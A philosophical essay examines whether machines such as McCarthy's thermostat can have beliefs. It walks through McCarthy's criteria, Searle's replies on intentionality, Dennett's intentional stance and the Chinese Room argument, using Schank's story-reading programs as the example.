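McCarthy stated the preference for economy more exactly for one kind of case. If two accounts of a machine's beliefs explain everything it does equally well, and one ascribes all the beliefs that the other does plus some more, the account with fewer beliefs is better. This rule is meant to ensure that a stone, which does nothing and does not change, has no beliefs.

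McCarthy wrote that β is true if the conditions are satisfied, as though a belief predicate either passes or fails. But he worded several of the conditions as preferences, and did not say, for example, how much consistency is worth giving up for a more economical predicate.

### A thermostat set to 20 °C

McCarthy's simple thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it as it is. He ascribed three beliefs to it, one for each state, and one goal that is the same in every state.

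| Thermometer reading | Message to the furnace | Belief | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 °C or below | Turn the heat on | "The room is too cold" | "The room should be OK" |
| Between 19 and 21 °C | None | "The room is OK" | "The room should be OK" |
| 21 °C or above | Turn the heat off | "The room is too hot" | "The room should be OK" |

At 20 °C the heat may be on or off, depending on whether the room is warming up or cooling down. The thermostat is in its middle state either way, so no belief predicate based on these three states could give it a reliable opinion about whether the heat is on. McCarthy wrote that the thermostat had no opinion about this, the weather, or who won the battle of Waterloo.

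McCarthy compared the thermostat's beliefs with his criteria and found that they did well, although some of the criteria hardly apply. The beliefs change reasonably, since they arise from observation through the thermometer. They are consistent because the thermostat is in only one state at a time. McCarthy attributed their consistency to their being independent of one another, but that is not quite right, because a room cannot be both too cold and too hot. The thermostat has no introspective beliefs and needs none. It does not reason either, so the criterion about obvious consequences hardly applies. One could argue that a thermostat that believes the room is too cold should also believe that it is not too hot, but the extra belief would make the predicate less economical.

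The thermostat's actions fit its goal. At 18 °C it believes that the room is too cold and turns on the heat, which brings the room closer to being OK. Strictly, the criterion requires the thermostat to do what it *believes* will achieve its goal, and none of its three beliefs is about what heating does. McCarthy claimed only that the beliefs lead to actions that fit the goal. On communication, he first wrote that the thermostat sends the furnace a message that the room is too cold or too hot, but then counted its messages as commands, which his criteria do not cover.

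McCarthy admitted that ascribing these beliefs to a thermostat had only modest intellectual benefit. The best case for doing so is that predicates that fit a whole family of machines are preferable. Thermostats measure and represent temperature in different ways, but the same three beliefs and goal fit all of them.

A slightly more complex predicate would give the thermostat one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. McCarthy was not sure which predicate was better, but he favoured ascribing beliefs about the actual temperature when considering errors in the thermometer. Suppose the thermometer reads two degrees low in a room at 20 °C. The thermostat believes the temperature is 18 °C and turns on the heat. It has acted rationally on a false belief, so the thermometer needs replacing but the switch does not.

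McCarthy had reasoned like this when his house became too hot upstairs. He considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken; a stuck valve had prevented a controller from turning off the hot water. He also wanted to say that a thermostat still knows whether the room is too cold after someone cuts its wires to the furnace, since this might help a person fix it. A structural definition makes this easy to say, because the thermostat is in the same state as before and so has the same belief, even though its messages no longer reach the furnace.

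### Two rival sets of beliefs

McCarthy did not test his criteria on a bad set of beliefs for the thermostat, so the two bad sets below were invented for this report.

The first alternative predicate keeps all of McCarthy's ascriptions and adds the belief "Wellington won the battle of Waterloo" in every state. This belief contradicts nothing, never changes and leads to no irrational action, so most of the criteria do not count against it. The criterion of economy does, because the new predicate ascribes an extra belief without explaining anything more. Even if someone considered the new predicate reasonably good, the thermostat would not count as having a belief about Waterloo, because McCarthy's predicate is also good and does not ascribe one.

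But the demand for economy may exclude too many beliefs. One could also drop "The room is OK", since the thermostat sends no message in that state, and perhaps two beliefs account for its behaviour as well as three. McCarthy could answer that the third belief explains why the thermostat leaves the heat alone when its goal has been met. A more radical critic would drop the goal and all the beliefs and explain the thermostat by its metal strip and switch. McCarthy agreed that people can understand thermostats that way. If that counts as accounting for the behaviour, the most economical predicate ascribes no beliefs to any machine whose workings we know. His criterion works only if "account for" means making sense of the behaviour in terms of beliefs and goals, and then it presupposes that this is a good way to describe the machine.

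The other rival swaps two of the beliefs. The thermostat then believes that the room is too hot at 19 °C or below and too cold at 21 °C or above. If its goal is that the room should be OK, it behaves irrationally, because it turns on the heat when it believes that the room is too hot. To make the swap work, one has to change the goal to "the room should not be OK". This explains what the thermostat does at both extremes, since it heats a room that it thinks is too hot and stops heating one that it thinks is too cold. But it does not explain what happens between those temperatures, where the thermostat believes that the room is OK, wants it not to be, and does nothing.

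A stranger goal, "If the room is not OK, it should get further from being OK," fits all three states. Given this goal, the thermostat acts rationally at every temperature. The swapped predicate is as consistent as McCarthy's, ascribes just as many beliefs and changes them just as often. The goal is more complicated, but McCarthy's economy criterion measures the number of beliefs and how much they change, not how complicated they are. His exact test for economy does not apply either, because neither predicate contains the other.

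The best reason to reject the swap is that it makes the thermostat wrong about the room at every reading outside the middle band, even when the thermometer works perfectly. McCarthy did require that beliefs about the surroundings come from observation. If we take this to mean that a working sensor usually produces true beliefs, it rules out the swap. But he did not say so, and he expressly did not define a good predicate as one that ascribes true beliefs. He could appeal to his general requirement that a good predicate agree with our ideas about what the machine would believe. That excludes the swap, but only because we have already decided what the thermostat believes.

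It matters whether the swap is excluded, because of the rule that all reasonably good predicates must agree. At 18 °C, McCarthy's predicate ascribes the belief that the room is too cold, and the swapped one that it is too hot. If both were reasonably good, the thermostat would have neither belief. It could believe only that the room is OK, when the reading is between 19 and 21 °C.

### How often would good ascriptions disagree?

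McCarthy knew his criteria were vague. He thought more work would make them somewhat more precise, but that they should stay rather vague because we want to ascribe belief in a family of cases. A designer building beliefs into a particular program would still need precise axioms. He wrote that the vagueness would be bad if widely different sets of beliefs for the same machine all met the criteria, or if the criteria allowed ascriptions very different from our intuitions.

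McCarthy conjectured, but did not prove, that this probably would not happen with "systems of practical interest". One of his reasons was an analogy with cryptograms, which almost never have two different solutions unless they are very short. A thermostat with three states is like a very short cryptogram, so the analogy gives little reason to expect only one solution in its case.

The thermostat's beliefs also have very little internal structure, since on McCarthy's account it need not understand the concept "too cold". We can therefore treat each belief as a single label, and two labels are easy to swap. Swapping would be harder in a machine that applied "too cold" to the kitchen, the bedroom and the bathwater, and drew conclusions from its beliefs about each. We would have to swap "cold" and "hot" in every belief, then adjust the machine's conclusions and goals to match.

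McCarthy also argued that if radically different ascriptions were equally good, we would notice ambiguities we could not resolve when we ascribed beliefs to people we know. We seldom have this trouble, at least with simple beliefs, but that might be because we all interpret each other with the same habits and never try the alternatives. Our acquaintances also have many connected beliefs and can tell us about them, so our success in interpreting them is not much evidence about thermostats.

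## Does a thermostat really believe anything?

McCarthy's criteria can show which beliefs a thermostat has only if it has some. In a digression in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle denied that it has any. He was answering critics who held that the Chinese Room as a whole might understand Chinese even though the man inside does not. Searle replied that, by that reasoning, his stomach might understand things too, since someone could describe digestion as information processing. He then complained that writers on AI often blur the line between things that have minds and things that don't, and gave McCarthy's sentence about thermostats as his example.

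### One minute of taking it seriously

Searle asserted without argument that thermostats have no beliefs, and added that he suspected people in AI claimed otherwise because they did not expect anyone to take them seriously. So he asked his readers to think hard for one minute about what it would take to establish that the "hunk of metal on the wall" had real beliefs. Its beliefs would need content, a direction of fit and conditions of satisfaction. It would have to be possible for them to be strong or weak; nervous, anxious or secure; dogmatic, rational or superstitious; blind faiths or "hesitant cogitations".

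Every belief has content, a direction of fit and conditions of satisfaction, and McCarthy could claim that the thermostat's beliefs have them too. "The room is too cold" is a content, and the thermostat's belief is false if the thermometer reads low. The rest of Searle's list describes the ways in which people hold their beliefs. An engineer could imitate some of them. A thermostat with two thermometers might wait longer before acting when the readings disagree, which would be a little like having a weaker belief. Nobody would know how to make it superstitious, but it isn't clear why a believer must be capable of superstition. A woman who could no longer feel anxious after a brain injury could still believe that it was raining. McCarthy never denied that a thermostat has little in common with a person, and Searle's list doesn't show how much they must have in common for the thermostat to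 have beliefs.

Searle also objected that if thermostats have beliefs, as McCarthy claimed, then "the mind is everywhere", and strong AI cannot be a science of the mind, because such a science should tell us what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers. This objection infers too readily that anything with a belief has a mind. Physicists ascribe mass to everything and can still explain how a star differs from a stone. A theory that ascribes three beliefs to a thermostat can likewise explain what people have in addition, such as beliefs about their own beliefs.

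Searle also stretched McCarthy's claim. McCarthy had said that most machines capable of solving problems seem to have beliefs. Searle took him to mean "most" of the machines in the room, and listed the telephone, tape recorder, adding machine and light switch.

Searle (1984) returned to the subject on BBC radio in *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, telling listeners that McCarthy's sentence was his all-time favourite among exaggerated claims for the computer. He said he admired McCarthy's courage and had once asked him what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy replied that it had three: that the room was too hot, that it was too cold and that it was just right. He was answering seriously, since the same three beliefs appear in his 1979 paper. Searle retold the story in *Minds, Brains and Science*, the book of the lectures, where it reads as a joke at McCarthy's expense.

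In the lecture Searle promised to refute such claims decisively, but the argument he gave, about syntax and semantics, applies to computer programs. The usual thermostat of the time was a strip of metal and a switch. It ran a program only in the trivial sense in which Searle said that the pen on his desk runs the program "Stay there", so he needed a different argument against thermostat beliefs.

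### Thirsty people and thirsty lawns

In "Intrinsic intentionality", his 1980 response to the commentators, Searle compared two remarks. If someone says that Jimmy Carter, then the American president, believes he can win the election, the remark is about a psychological state that Carter either has or lacks. If someone says that the German sentence "Es regnet" means that it's raining, the remark describes what German speakers mean when they use the sentence, and nobody supposes that the sentence itself has a mental life. Searle said that Carter's belief has intrinsic intentionality. He called the remark about the German sentence an *observer-relative* ascription, because it depends on the intentionality of other people.

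Searle thought McCarthy had mistaken an observer-relative ascription for a statement about real mental states. He traced the mistake to the way people apply the language of their own purposes to the tools they design. A householder without a thermostat has to notice that the room is cold, want it to be warmer and adjust the boiler. When a thermostat takes over the job, people keep using the words that described the householder.

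In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle later divided the observer-relative cases into derived and *as-if* cases. A man who says he is thirsty because he has had nothing to drink all day has a real desire to drink, with intrinsic intentionality. A French sentence meaning "I am very thirsty" has derived intentionality, because it really has that meaning but gets it from French speakers. A gardener who says his lawn is thirsty ascribes only as-if intentionality to it. The lawn behaves in some respects as if it wanted water, but it wants nothing, and nobody uses it to mean anything. Searle did not consider as-if intentionality a kind of intentionality.

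A thermostat can involve both derived and as-if intentionality. The number 18 on its dial refers to a temperature because people read it that way, so the number has derived intentionality. Searle would say that the thermostat's belief that the room is too cold is only as-if. His 1980 explanation doesn't cover all as-if cases, since people also call grass thirsty, and nobody designed grass to take over a job from people. People seem to use mental terms whenever a thing behaves as if it had the mental state, whether or not anyone built it for a purpose.

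The distinction explains how people could talk about a thermostat's beliefs if it had none, but it doesn't show that the thermostat has none, because one must first decide whether it is more like Carter or the lawn. The neuropsychologist John Marshall, one of the commentators, suggested that science might overturn Searle's certainty about thermostats, just as it had overturned the certainty that tables are solid. Searle answered that physicists had discovered new facts about the fine structure of tables, whereas we already know the relevant facts about thermostats. He wrote that we would have to find, for example, that by some miracle thermostats had nervous systems capable of supporting mental states to establish that they had beliefs in exactly his sense.

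McCarthy also thought we fully understand how a thermostat works, but he drew the opposite conclusion because he did not think a believer needs a nervous system. Searle therefore assumes, in his answer to Marshall, the point that McCarthy disputed.

### Fooling it with a candle

In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy denied holding a "pantheistic notion" that all machinery, including telephones, light switches and calculators, has beliefs. He wrote that ascribing beliefs to a system is useful only if the beliefs satisfy axioms like those in his 1979 paper and are the best way to express what someone knows about the system. Thermostats "sometimes" meet these conditions. A light switch presumably doesn't, because someone who knows that up is on and down is off learns nothing more from being told that the switch believes someone wants light.

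McCarthy's example was an adult telling a child how to turn off the furnace. If she holds a candle under the thermostat, she will fool it into thinking that the room is too hot. He thought this made proper use of concepts the child already has, since she knows what it is to fool her brother and can apply this to the thermostat without knowing anything about metal strips. She might even work out that a bag of ice would fool it the other way. The adult could have said instead that heat near the box turns off the furnace, which supports the same predictions. But from the word "fool" the child also learns that the room is not really too hot, and that the thermostat is doing what would be appropriate if it were.

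The candle also raises a difficulty for Searle's claim that such remarks are about the observers. While the candle is burning, nobody believes that the room is too hot. The child knows that it isn't, and the designer of the thermostat may have no belief about the room. So the false belief can't be a person's belief described in another way. Searle could reply that a misprinted railway timetable may give the wrong time for a train although nobody, including the printer, believes that the train leaves then. The entry is false because of how people use timetables. Similarly, the thermostat makes an error only because people use it to respond to the temperature of the room, since its metal strip has bent exactly as far as the heat around it makes it bend.

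This seems right about the thermostat, and it shows that being able to attribute a false belief to a machine doesn't prove that the machine has beliefs of its own. But Searle's reply allows for more than an as-if error. A timetable entry can be false, and if the comparison holds, the thermostat's state can really misrepresent the room, though its intentionality is derived.

McCarthy compared ascribing beliefs to thermostats with including 0 and 1 in the number system. If people only dealt with empty collections and single objects, they would not need numbers. But mathematicians include 0 and 1 because the system works better with them. Without 0, for instance, 5 − 5 would have no answer. McCarthy thought that anyone who wants to formalise belief must treat the simple cases as well as the interesting ones.

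The comparison between the thermostat and the numbers 0 and 1 is better than it may look. Euclid defined a number as a multitude of units, which leaves out 1, and people who first met 0 as a number could reasonably have objected that it counts nothing. They would have been right about the older concept, but mathematicians still gained by extending it. However, 0 was accepted as a number because it obeys the general laws of arithmetic, such as a + b = b + a, along with a few special rules of its own. The case for the thermostat is weaker, because its beliefs do not combine at all, whereas people's beliefs combine to produce further beliefs, and because several of McCarthy's own criteria hardly apply to it.

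Searle addressed proposals of this sort in a reply to Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, who had suggested that "believe" was a prescientific idea with no place in a future science of the mind. Searle answered that even if scientists one day put people and thermostats on a single continuum, by our current concept of belief people have beliefs and thermostats don't. This is a fair answer to someone who reports a discovery about thermostats, but it has less force against someone who proposes extending the concept because doing so makes a better theory.

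Donald Walter of the Brain Research Institute in Los Angeles also used the thermostat, but for a different purpose. His "The thermostat and the philosophy professor" is a dialogue in which he answers sentences quoted from Searle's article. Searle had dismissed as absurd the view that a man and a set of water pipes might together understand Chinese when neither does so alone. Walter replied that neither a thermostat's metal strip nor the furnace can keep a room's temperature within limits alone, but together they do. His example is a reason to be wary of Searle's phrase "hunk of metal", which directs attention to a part when the capacity may belong to a larger whole. But anyone can check with a thermometer that the room stays warm, and Searle could agree that the strip and the furnace jointly control the temperature while still denying that they jointly believe anything about it.

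### Dennett's richer thermostat

In a draft about Searle's argument, McCarthy (1987) wrote that he and Dennett both advocated ascribing beliefs and desires to machines when this helps people understand their behaviour. Dennett had set out the idea in "Intentional Systems" (1971), using the example of a chess computer. Predicting its next move from the physics of its circuits would take far too long, and predicting it from the details of its program would also be very hard. An opponent does better to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and then look for its best move.

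Dennett called this last approach the *intentional stance*. Someone who adopts it decides to treat a thing as a rational agent and works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its purpose and its place in the world. They then predict that it will do what would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true.

In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett claimed that anything whose behaviour people can predict reliably and extensively in this way is a believer in the full sense. He considered the objection that this would make everything a believer. One could say that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. But attributing these beliefs and desires to the lectern doesn't help anyone predict its behaviour, because everyone already knew it would stay put. This is a more definite answer to Searle's worry that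 the mind would be everywhere than McCarthy's appeal to what someone finds it best to say.

Dennett thought that ascribing beliefs about rooms and boilers to an ordinary thermostat claims too much, since the thermostat has no concept of heat. The same control mechanism could be attached to a float in a water tank or used to regulate the speed of a train. At most, it believes that something is too much this or too little that. He then imagined giving the thermostat an eye that can recognise people huddling and shivering, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. With each addition, the device would suit fewer other jobs, and fewer interpretations would fit its internal states. Eventually only one interpretation is left in practice, and Dennett says that the device then has beliefs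 about heat and about this very room.

He insisted that there is no magic moment at which the thermostat begins to represent the world. People who accept that the final machine has beliefs should find this persuasive, and may be willing to say that the original had beliefs in a very minimal sense. But a gradual series doesn't show that its two ends are alike. Children differ from adults, even though there is no particular day on which a child becomes an adult. Searle would also deny that the final machine has beliefs, because he thought that adding cameras and motors to a program adds nothing to its understanding. For him, each step in Dennett's series makes the as-if description more useful but adds no intrinsic intentionality.

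Dennett thought that beliefs are more than an invention of the person who adopts the stance. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he considered pictures of regular black and white bars in which some of the dots had changed colour at random. Describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes less information than listing every dot, unless there is so much noise that the bars disappear. He proposed that a pattern is real if some such shorter description exists, even if nobody has noticed it, and that beliefs are real patterns in what people do. This avoids the difficulty that something might be a believer for an ignorant observer but not for a clever one, since a clever observer who ignored the pattern would miss something real. But he admitted that two people might find different patterns in the same behaviour, ascribe different beliefs, and be equally right, with no deeper fact to decide between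 them.

Searle could not accept that admission about his own beliefs. He would say that if two interpreters disagreed about whether he was thinking of Kansas City, at most one would be right.

### The coin machine in Panama

Dennett also attacked the idea that people's intentionality is different in kind from a machine's. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), he described a drinks machine built in the United States to accept quarters. When a quarter goes in, the machine enters a state Dennett called Q. If someone puts in a metal slug of the right size and weight, the machine enters state Q by mistake. Suppose the owners then ship the machine to Panama, where a local coin, the quarter-balboa, also puts it into state Q. Once the Panamanians have chosen the machine to accept quarter-balboas, state Q means that a quarter-balboa has gone in, and the machine makes a mistake if it accepts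 an American quarter. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so whether it is right or wrong depends on what people are using it for.

Searle could accept all this as a good description of derived intentionality. Dennett then argued that people are in the same position. Natural selection shaped human brains to do certain jobs, much as the engineers and the Panamanians gave the machine its jobs, and human mental states get their content from those jobs. If so, human intentionality is derived too, although natural selection has no intentions from which to derive it.

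Dennett illustrated this conclusion by imagining a man who wants to survive in a sleeping capsule until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to carry and protect it. The robot must find energy, avoid danger and sometimes make plans its builder never thought of, but it has all its goals because of him. Dennett argued that people are likewise machines that carry genes into the future, so anyone who says that the robot's goals are not really its own should say the same about people.

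Searle has a reason to resist the comparison. In "Intrinsic intentionality" he held that nothing has a function except relative to an observer. If so, natural selection gives brains no functions, and so it cannot be the source of the content of people's beliefs. He also held that, in at least one important sense, what happens in the brain determines what a visual experience is of, so a brain in a vat could have the same experience as a person looking at a tree. On that view, a traveller does not start thinking about different coins just because she is flown to Panama. Philosophers who think content depends on causes outside the head would dispute this.

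The coin machine shows that a state can be right or wrong without having intrinsic intentionality. This does not prove that intrinsic intentionality is a myth, but because the machine is also capable of error, anyone who believes in intrinsic intentionality has to identify something else that people have and the machine lacks.

### What more could a brain do?

Dennett had already pressed Searle on this in 1982, after Searle reviewed *The Mind's I*, which Dennett had edited with the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter. In an exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, Dennett agreed that a program considered purely as a set of rules causes nothing, but said that a program running on a computer can really control an oil refinery. He called powers of this sort *control powers*. According to Dennett, Searle had admitted in conversation that a program on a silicon chip could in principle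 duplicate all the control powers of a human brain, and run a human body so well that nobody watching could tell the difference. Searle nonetheless said that the body might have no mind, because the chip might lack some other causal power of the brain.

Dennett asked where the physical effects of this other power would show up. They could not show up in the person's behaviour, including what she says about her feelings, because the chip would produce the same behaviour. He argued that just as anything that keeps a person from starving, lets her grow and tastes good is food, anything that does everything a brain does to control a body is a brain in the only sense that matters.

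Searle replied that the effects show up in the brain itself. Feeling thirsty is a feature of the brain caused by its neurons, just as liquidity is a feature of water caused by its molecules. He saw nothing odd in two systems behaving alike when only one has mental states. A steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed, though they work on different principles.

The locomotives show that two machines can perform equally well and work differently. But an engineer who lifts the covers can point to the boiler in the steam locomotive and say what it does. Searle could not do the same for belief. Walter had complained in 1980 that Searle set "causal powers" against formal programs without describing those powers, and Searle told the commentators that he did not know how the brain produces mental phenomena, and that apparently no one else did either. He was entitled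 to believe that brains produce beliefs without knowing how, just as people knew that food nourished them long before anyone understood digestion. But he had no way to tell whether a machine built differently could produce them too.

### How do you know that anyone else has beliefs?

The absence of such a test led to an old philosophical problem. When Searle presented the Chinese Room, some listeners at Yale asked how he knew that other people understand Chinese, or anything else. They said he knew only by people's behaviour, so if a computer behaved as well as people do, he must ascribe understanding to it too. Searle called this the *other minds reply*.

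McCarthy made much the same point in December 1989, in drafts of a letter to *Scientific American*. He imagined a scientist who could observe the inner states of a system that converses in Chinese, match them with beliefs and goals, and explain most of its behaviour by assuming that it does what it believes will achieve its goals. When he considered whether we should say that such a system knows Chinese, he wrote, "I claim that we have no better evidence that Searle knows English."

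Searle thought the objection deserved only a short answer. The problem, he wrote, "is not about how I know that other people have cognitive states", but about what he is ascribing to them when he says that they do. If the Chinese Room shows that a system could run a program and produce the right answers without understanding, then understanding must be something other than doing those things. How anyone detects it is a separate matter. Doctors once diagnosed diabetes by tasting a patient's urine, but the sweetness was only a sign of the disease.

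This answers the Yale reply as Searle stated it, but only if the Chinese Room argument works. It does not answer McCarthy's remark if we take that as a point about evidence. Searle could try to show that he has better evidence about people than about machines. In discussing robots, he gave two reasons why it is natural to ascribe intentionality to apes and dogs. We cannot make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and we can see that they are made of similar stuff to ourselves, with eyes, a nose and skin. Other people are even more similar to us. Each of us knows that our own brain goes with beliefs, and can reasonably expect the same of other human brains.

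Marshall thought it rash to base such a momentous conclusion on chimpanzees looking quite like us, and believed that justifying it would take subtle experiments. He recalled that the French thinker Marin Mersenne, a friend of Descartes, had concluded that chimpanzees have no knowledge of the sounds they hear, and respond to them as the wheels of a clock respond to its weights. Physical resemblance is weak evidence of belief. A similar brain is better evidence, but only for creatures that have one. Searle allowed that Martians might have intentionality although their brains were made of different stuff. To judge whether a Martian had it, he would have to begin with its behaviour, as the Yale reply requires.

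Searle might then investigate how the Martian worked, and he said that he would stop ascribing intentionality to a robot once he learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. Walter replied with Hofstadter's remark that once someone programs a mental function, people soon stop regarding it as an essential part of thinking. Neuroscientists may one day explain every human movement by the firing of neurons, without mentioning beliefs, but Searle would not then conclude that people have no beliefs. So he must withdraw the ascription from the robot because he thinks a program, unlike neurons, is the wrong kind of cause, which the Chinese Room is meant to establish, and not merely because another explanation is available.

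McCarthy (1986) wrote in a set of notes that children develop the concepts of belief, desire and intention because these explain the behaviour of people and animals. Children find analogies between what they observe about themselves and what they observe about others, and do not need to know anything about neurons. He thought close counterparts of these concepts help in designing intelligent machines. He admitted that researchers who use them ignore some facts about human intelligence, such as the effects of cocaine.

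He was surely right about how children learn, but this doesn't settle what belief is. Children also learn to recognise water without knowing any chemistry, yet a clear liquid that quenched thirst but had a different composition would not be water. Belief might likewise depend on what a thing is made of, or it might be like a doorstop, which can be made of anything that does the job. How people use the word will not show which, since they have had very little experience with believers that are not animals.

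### Where the two men contradict each other

If McCarthy and Searle could not use the word "belief", they would describe the thermostat in much the same way. Both would say that it has three states, that these vary with the temperature, and that a candle can put it in the wrong state for the room's temperature. Both would also say that it doesn't understand the concept "too cold" and has no feelings about the cold. Searle would add that it has no intrinsic intentionality, but McCarthy never claimed that it had any in Searle's sense. Up to this point, their disagreement is about the word. McCarthy uses "belief" for any state that a good belief predicate picks out, however simple the machine, while Searle uses it for a state of the kind he finds in himself.

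They would still disagree about people. Searle thinks that when the householder believes the room is too cold, her brain causes a state that is about the room, and that a machine could match her behaviour exactly without being in any such state. He said so outright to Dennett. McCarthy's criteria do not take this difference into account. If one belief predicate fits the householder and an equally elaborate machine equally well, on his account both believe that the room is too cold. In the 1989 draft, he considered whether one should say that the machine "really has" its beliefs, and answered, "That's optional." He added that we have no better basis for ascribing mental states to each other. For Searle it could not be optional, because whether the machine has beliefs is a matter of fact, regardless of what we say.

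The thermostat is therefore a poor case for deciding between them. Someone could accept everything McCarthy says about people and still think three states are too few to be worth calling beliefs, as Dennett nearly did. Someone else could agree with Searle about intrinsic intentionality and still not object when engineers say a thermostat has beliefs. A better case would be a machine that does everything a believer does and differs only in what it is made of or how it works inside. Searle meant the man in the Chinese Room, whose answers are as good as a native speaker's, to be such a case.

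## What does the Chinese Room argument claim?

When Searle devised the Chinese Room, he had in mind programs that read short stories and answered questions about them. Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, and his colleagues wrote these programs in the 1970s. Searle chose them because he knew them better than similar work, and said that his argument did not depend on their details.

### A program that reads about restaurants

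Searle's example is a story about a man who orders a hamburger in a restaurant. It arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. In a second story, the man is very pleased with his hamburger and gives the waitress a large tip. If asked whether the man ate the hamburger, almost any reader will answer no for the first story and yes for the second, although neither story contains the answer.

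Readers can do this because they know what usually happens in restaurants. Schank and Robert Abelson called this kind of knowledge a *script*. The restaurant script in *Understanding Connected Text*, a set of university lecture slides, has seven steps: the customer goes to a restaurant, sits down, reads the menu, orders, eats, pays and leaves. The Yale program SAM (Script Applier Mechanism) matched the sentences of a story to steps in a script, then used the script to fill in what the storyteller had left out.

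Lehnert (1975), in *What Makes SAM Run?*, describes how the program handled a story in which John orders lobster, gets it quickly, leaves a large tip and goes. The story never mentions eating or a bill. SAM joined the events into a causal chain, in which each action leads to a state that makes the next action possible, and took the missing links from the script. It could then answer that John ate lobster and paid the bill. Asked whether he enjoyed the lobster, it replied, "Probably". It answered some "why" questions by looking up the next item in a fixed arrangement of goals. For example, leaving comes after paying, so SAM explained that John paid so that he could leave.

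The slides include a story very close to Searle's. John orders a hot dog, learns that there are none, asks for a hamburger, finds it burnt and leaves. SAM answered that John did not eat the hamburger because it was overdone, and that he did not pay because this had made him angry, though the story doesn't mention anger.

Lehnert acknowledged that SAM could handle a disappointment its script covered, such as a dish that had run out, but not a chair that collapsed under a customer. A related program, FRUMP, once applied the wrong script and treated the headline "Pope's death shakes the western hemisphere" as a report of an earthquake.

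The Yale researchers described these programs as understanding what they read. In *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, Schank and Abelson (1975) wrote that SAM could use scripts "to understand". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schank was inconsistent about what did the understanding. His 1978 paper attributed it to the computer in the title but to the program in the text.

Searle attacked two claims that he attributed to supporters of strong AI: that a machine like Schank's literally understands the story, and that what the machine and its program do explains how people understand it. He added in a note that he was not saying Schank himself was committed to these claims. But others did make claims of this kind, and Searle cited Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, who had written that the cognition they claimed for computers was exactly the same as that of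 human beings.

### Inside the room

Searle thought one way to test a theory of the mind was to ask what it would be like if his own mind worked the way the theory says all minds do. So he imagined carrying out the program's instructions himself. People lock him in a room and give him a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, and is not sure he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese or meaningless squiggles.

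They then give him a second batch of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. He can follow the rules because they identify the symbols only by their shape. Finally they give him a third batch, with more English rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back. He doesn't know what the people outside call any of this material or what it is for.

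| In the room | What it is, unknown to the man | In a computer running SAM |
|---|---|---|
| First batch of Chinese | A script: what usually happens in restaurants | Stored data |
| Second batch of Chinese | The story of the burnt hamburger | Input |
| Third batch of Chinese | Questions, such as "Did the man eat the hamburger?" | Further input |
| Rules in English | Instructions for answering the questions | The program |
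| Symbols the man hands back | Answers, such as "No, he did not" | Output |
| The man | The one who carries out the instructions | The computer |

Critics most often dispute the last row. Searle said that in the Chinese case he was the computer. Proponents of the systems reply say that he is only one part of the system, which as a whole may understand Chinese even though he does not.

The people outside also give the man stories and questions in English. After some practice with the rules, he answers as well as a native speaker in both languages, and someone who saw only the answers could not tell that he knows no Chinese. He answers the Chinese questions by matching shapes according to the rules, but in English he knows what a hamburger is and works out that a customer who storms out over a burnt one probably hasn't eaten it.

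This contrast let Searle identify what was missing in the Chinese case without first defining understanding, because the man does understand when he reads English. It also helped him answer critics who said that understanding comes in degrees. Searle agreed that it does, and said that he understood stories in English, less well in French and even less well in German. But he did not understand stories in Chinese at all, and he needed only clear cases like these for his argument.

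In later versions Searle left out the restaurant. The man has baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book, and the people outside can ask whatever they like. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), Searle imagines them asking the man his favourite colour. The man consults the rules and hands back symbols that, without his knowing it, mean he likes blue best but is also very fond of green. A rule book for open conversation would have to cover far more than SAM, which handled a few routine situations.

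McCarthy thought both sides had discussed the room without considering what such a rule book would contain. In his *Notes for Chinese Room symposium* (1990), he excluded two kinds of cheating. The rules must not work like ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program, which looked for certain words in a sentence and rearranged the sentence into a reply. McCarthy would not have said that such a program understood Chinese, and he knew Searle wouldn't either. The rules also must not help the man translate the questions into English, for instance with dictionary entries, because he could then answer them from his own knowledge of the world.

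The program in the Chinese Room responds as though it knew the facts familiar to an educated Chinese person. McCarthy thought that it would need a lot of stored information, none of it in English, and that nobody could write it without new ideas in AI. The rule book is therefore much more than a phrase book, though the man still could not read the facts stored in it.

### Two conclusions

Searle's first conclusion is that running a program is not sufficient for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia summarises the argument roughly as follows. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes anything that runs it understand Chinese. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. Therefore strong AI is false.

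One counterexample is enough to refute strong AI, as Searle defines it, because its supporters claim that any computer with the right program must understand Chinese. They hold that there is nothing more to understanding than running the right program.

Searle also concluded that Schank's computer understands nothing of any story in any language, but the counterexample alone does not establish this. If one patient takes a medicine and stays ill, the medicine is not a certain cure, but it may still have cured someone else. Searle tried to support his conclusion by saying that the computer has nothing more than he has in the Chinese case. He does have the whole program, but the computer also has circuits that he lacks.

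In 1990 Searle considered whether a computer's circuits might produce consciousness. His own computers gave off heat and made a humming noise, and he saw no logical reason why they could not give off consciousness too. He thought the idea was scientifically out of the question, but said that the Chinese Room argument was not meant to refute it.

Searle argued more cautiously for his second conclusion, that the program does not explain how people understand stories. His opponents could say that a person reading English is also manipulating formal symbols, only more of them. Searle found this incredible but admitted he had not shown it to be false. He also allowed that a program like Schank's might be part of how people understand stories, and objected only that nobody had given the slightest reason to believe it.

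He was right to be cautious, because something can help to explain a result without being sufficient for it, as flour helps to explain bread. Psychologists could also look for the missing reason by testing, for example, whether people who have read a restaurant story later misremember it as including steps that a script would have supplied. If they do, that would suggest that people use something like scripts, even if a machine that used scripts understood nothing.

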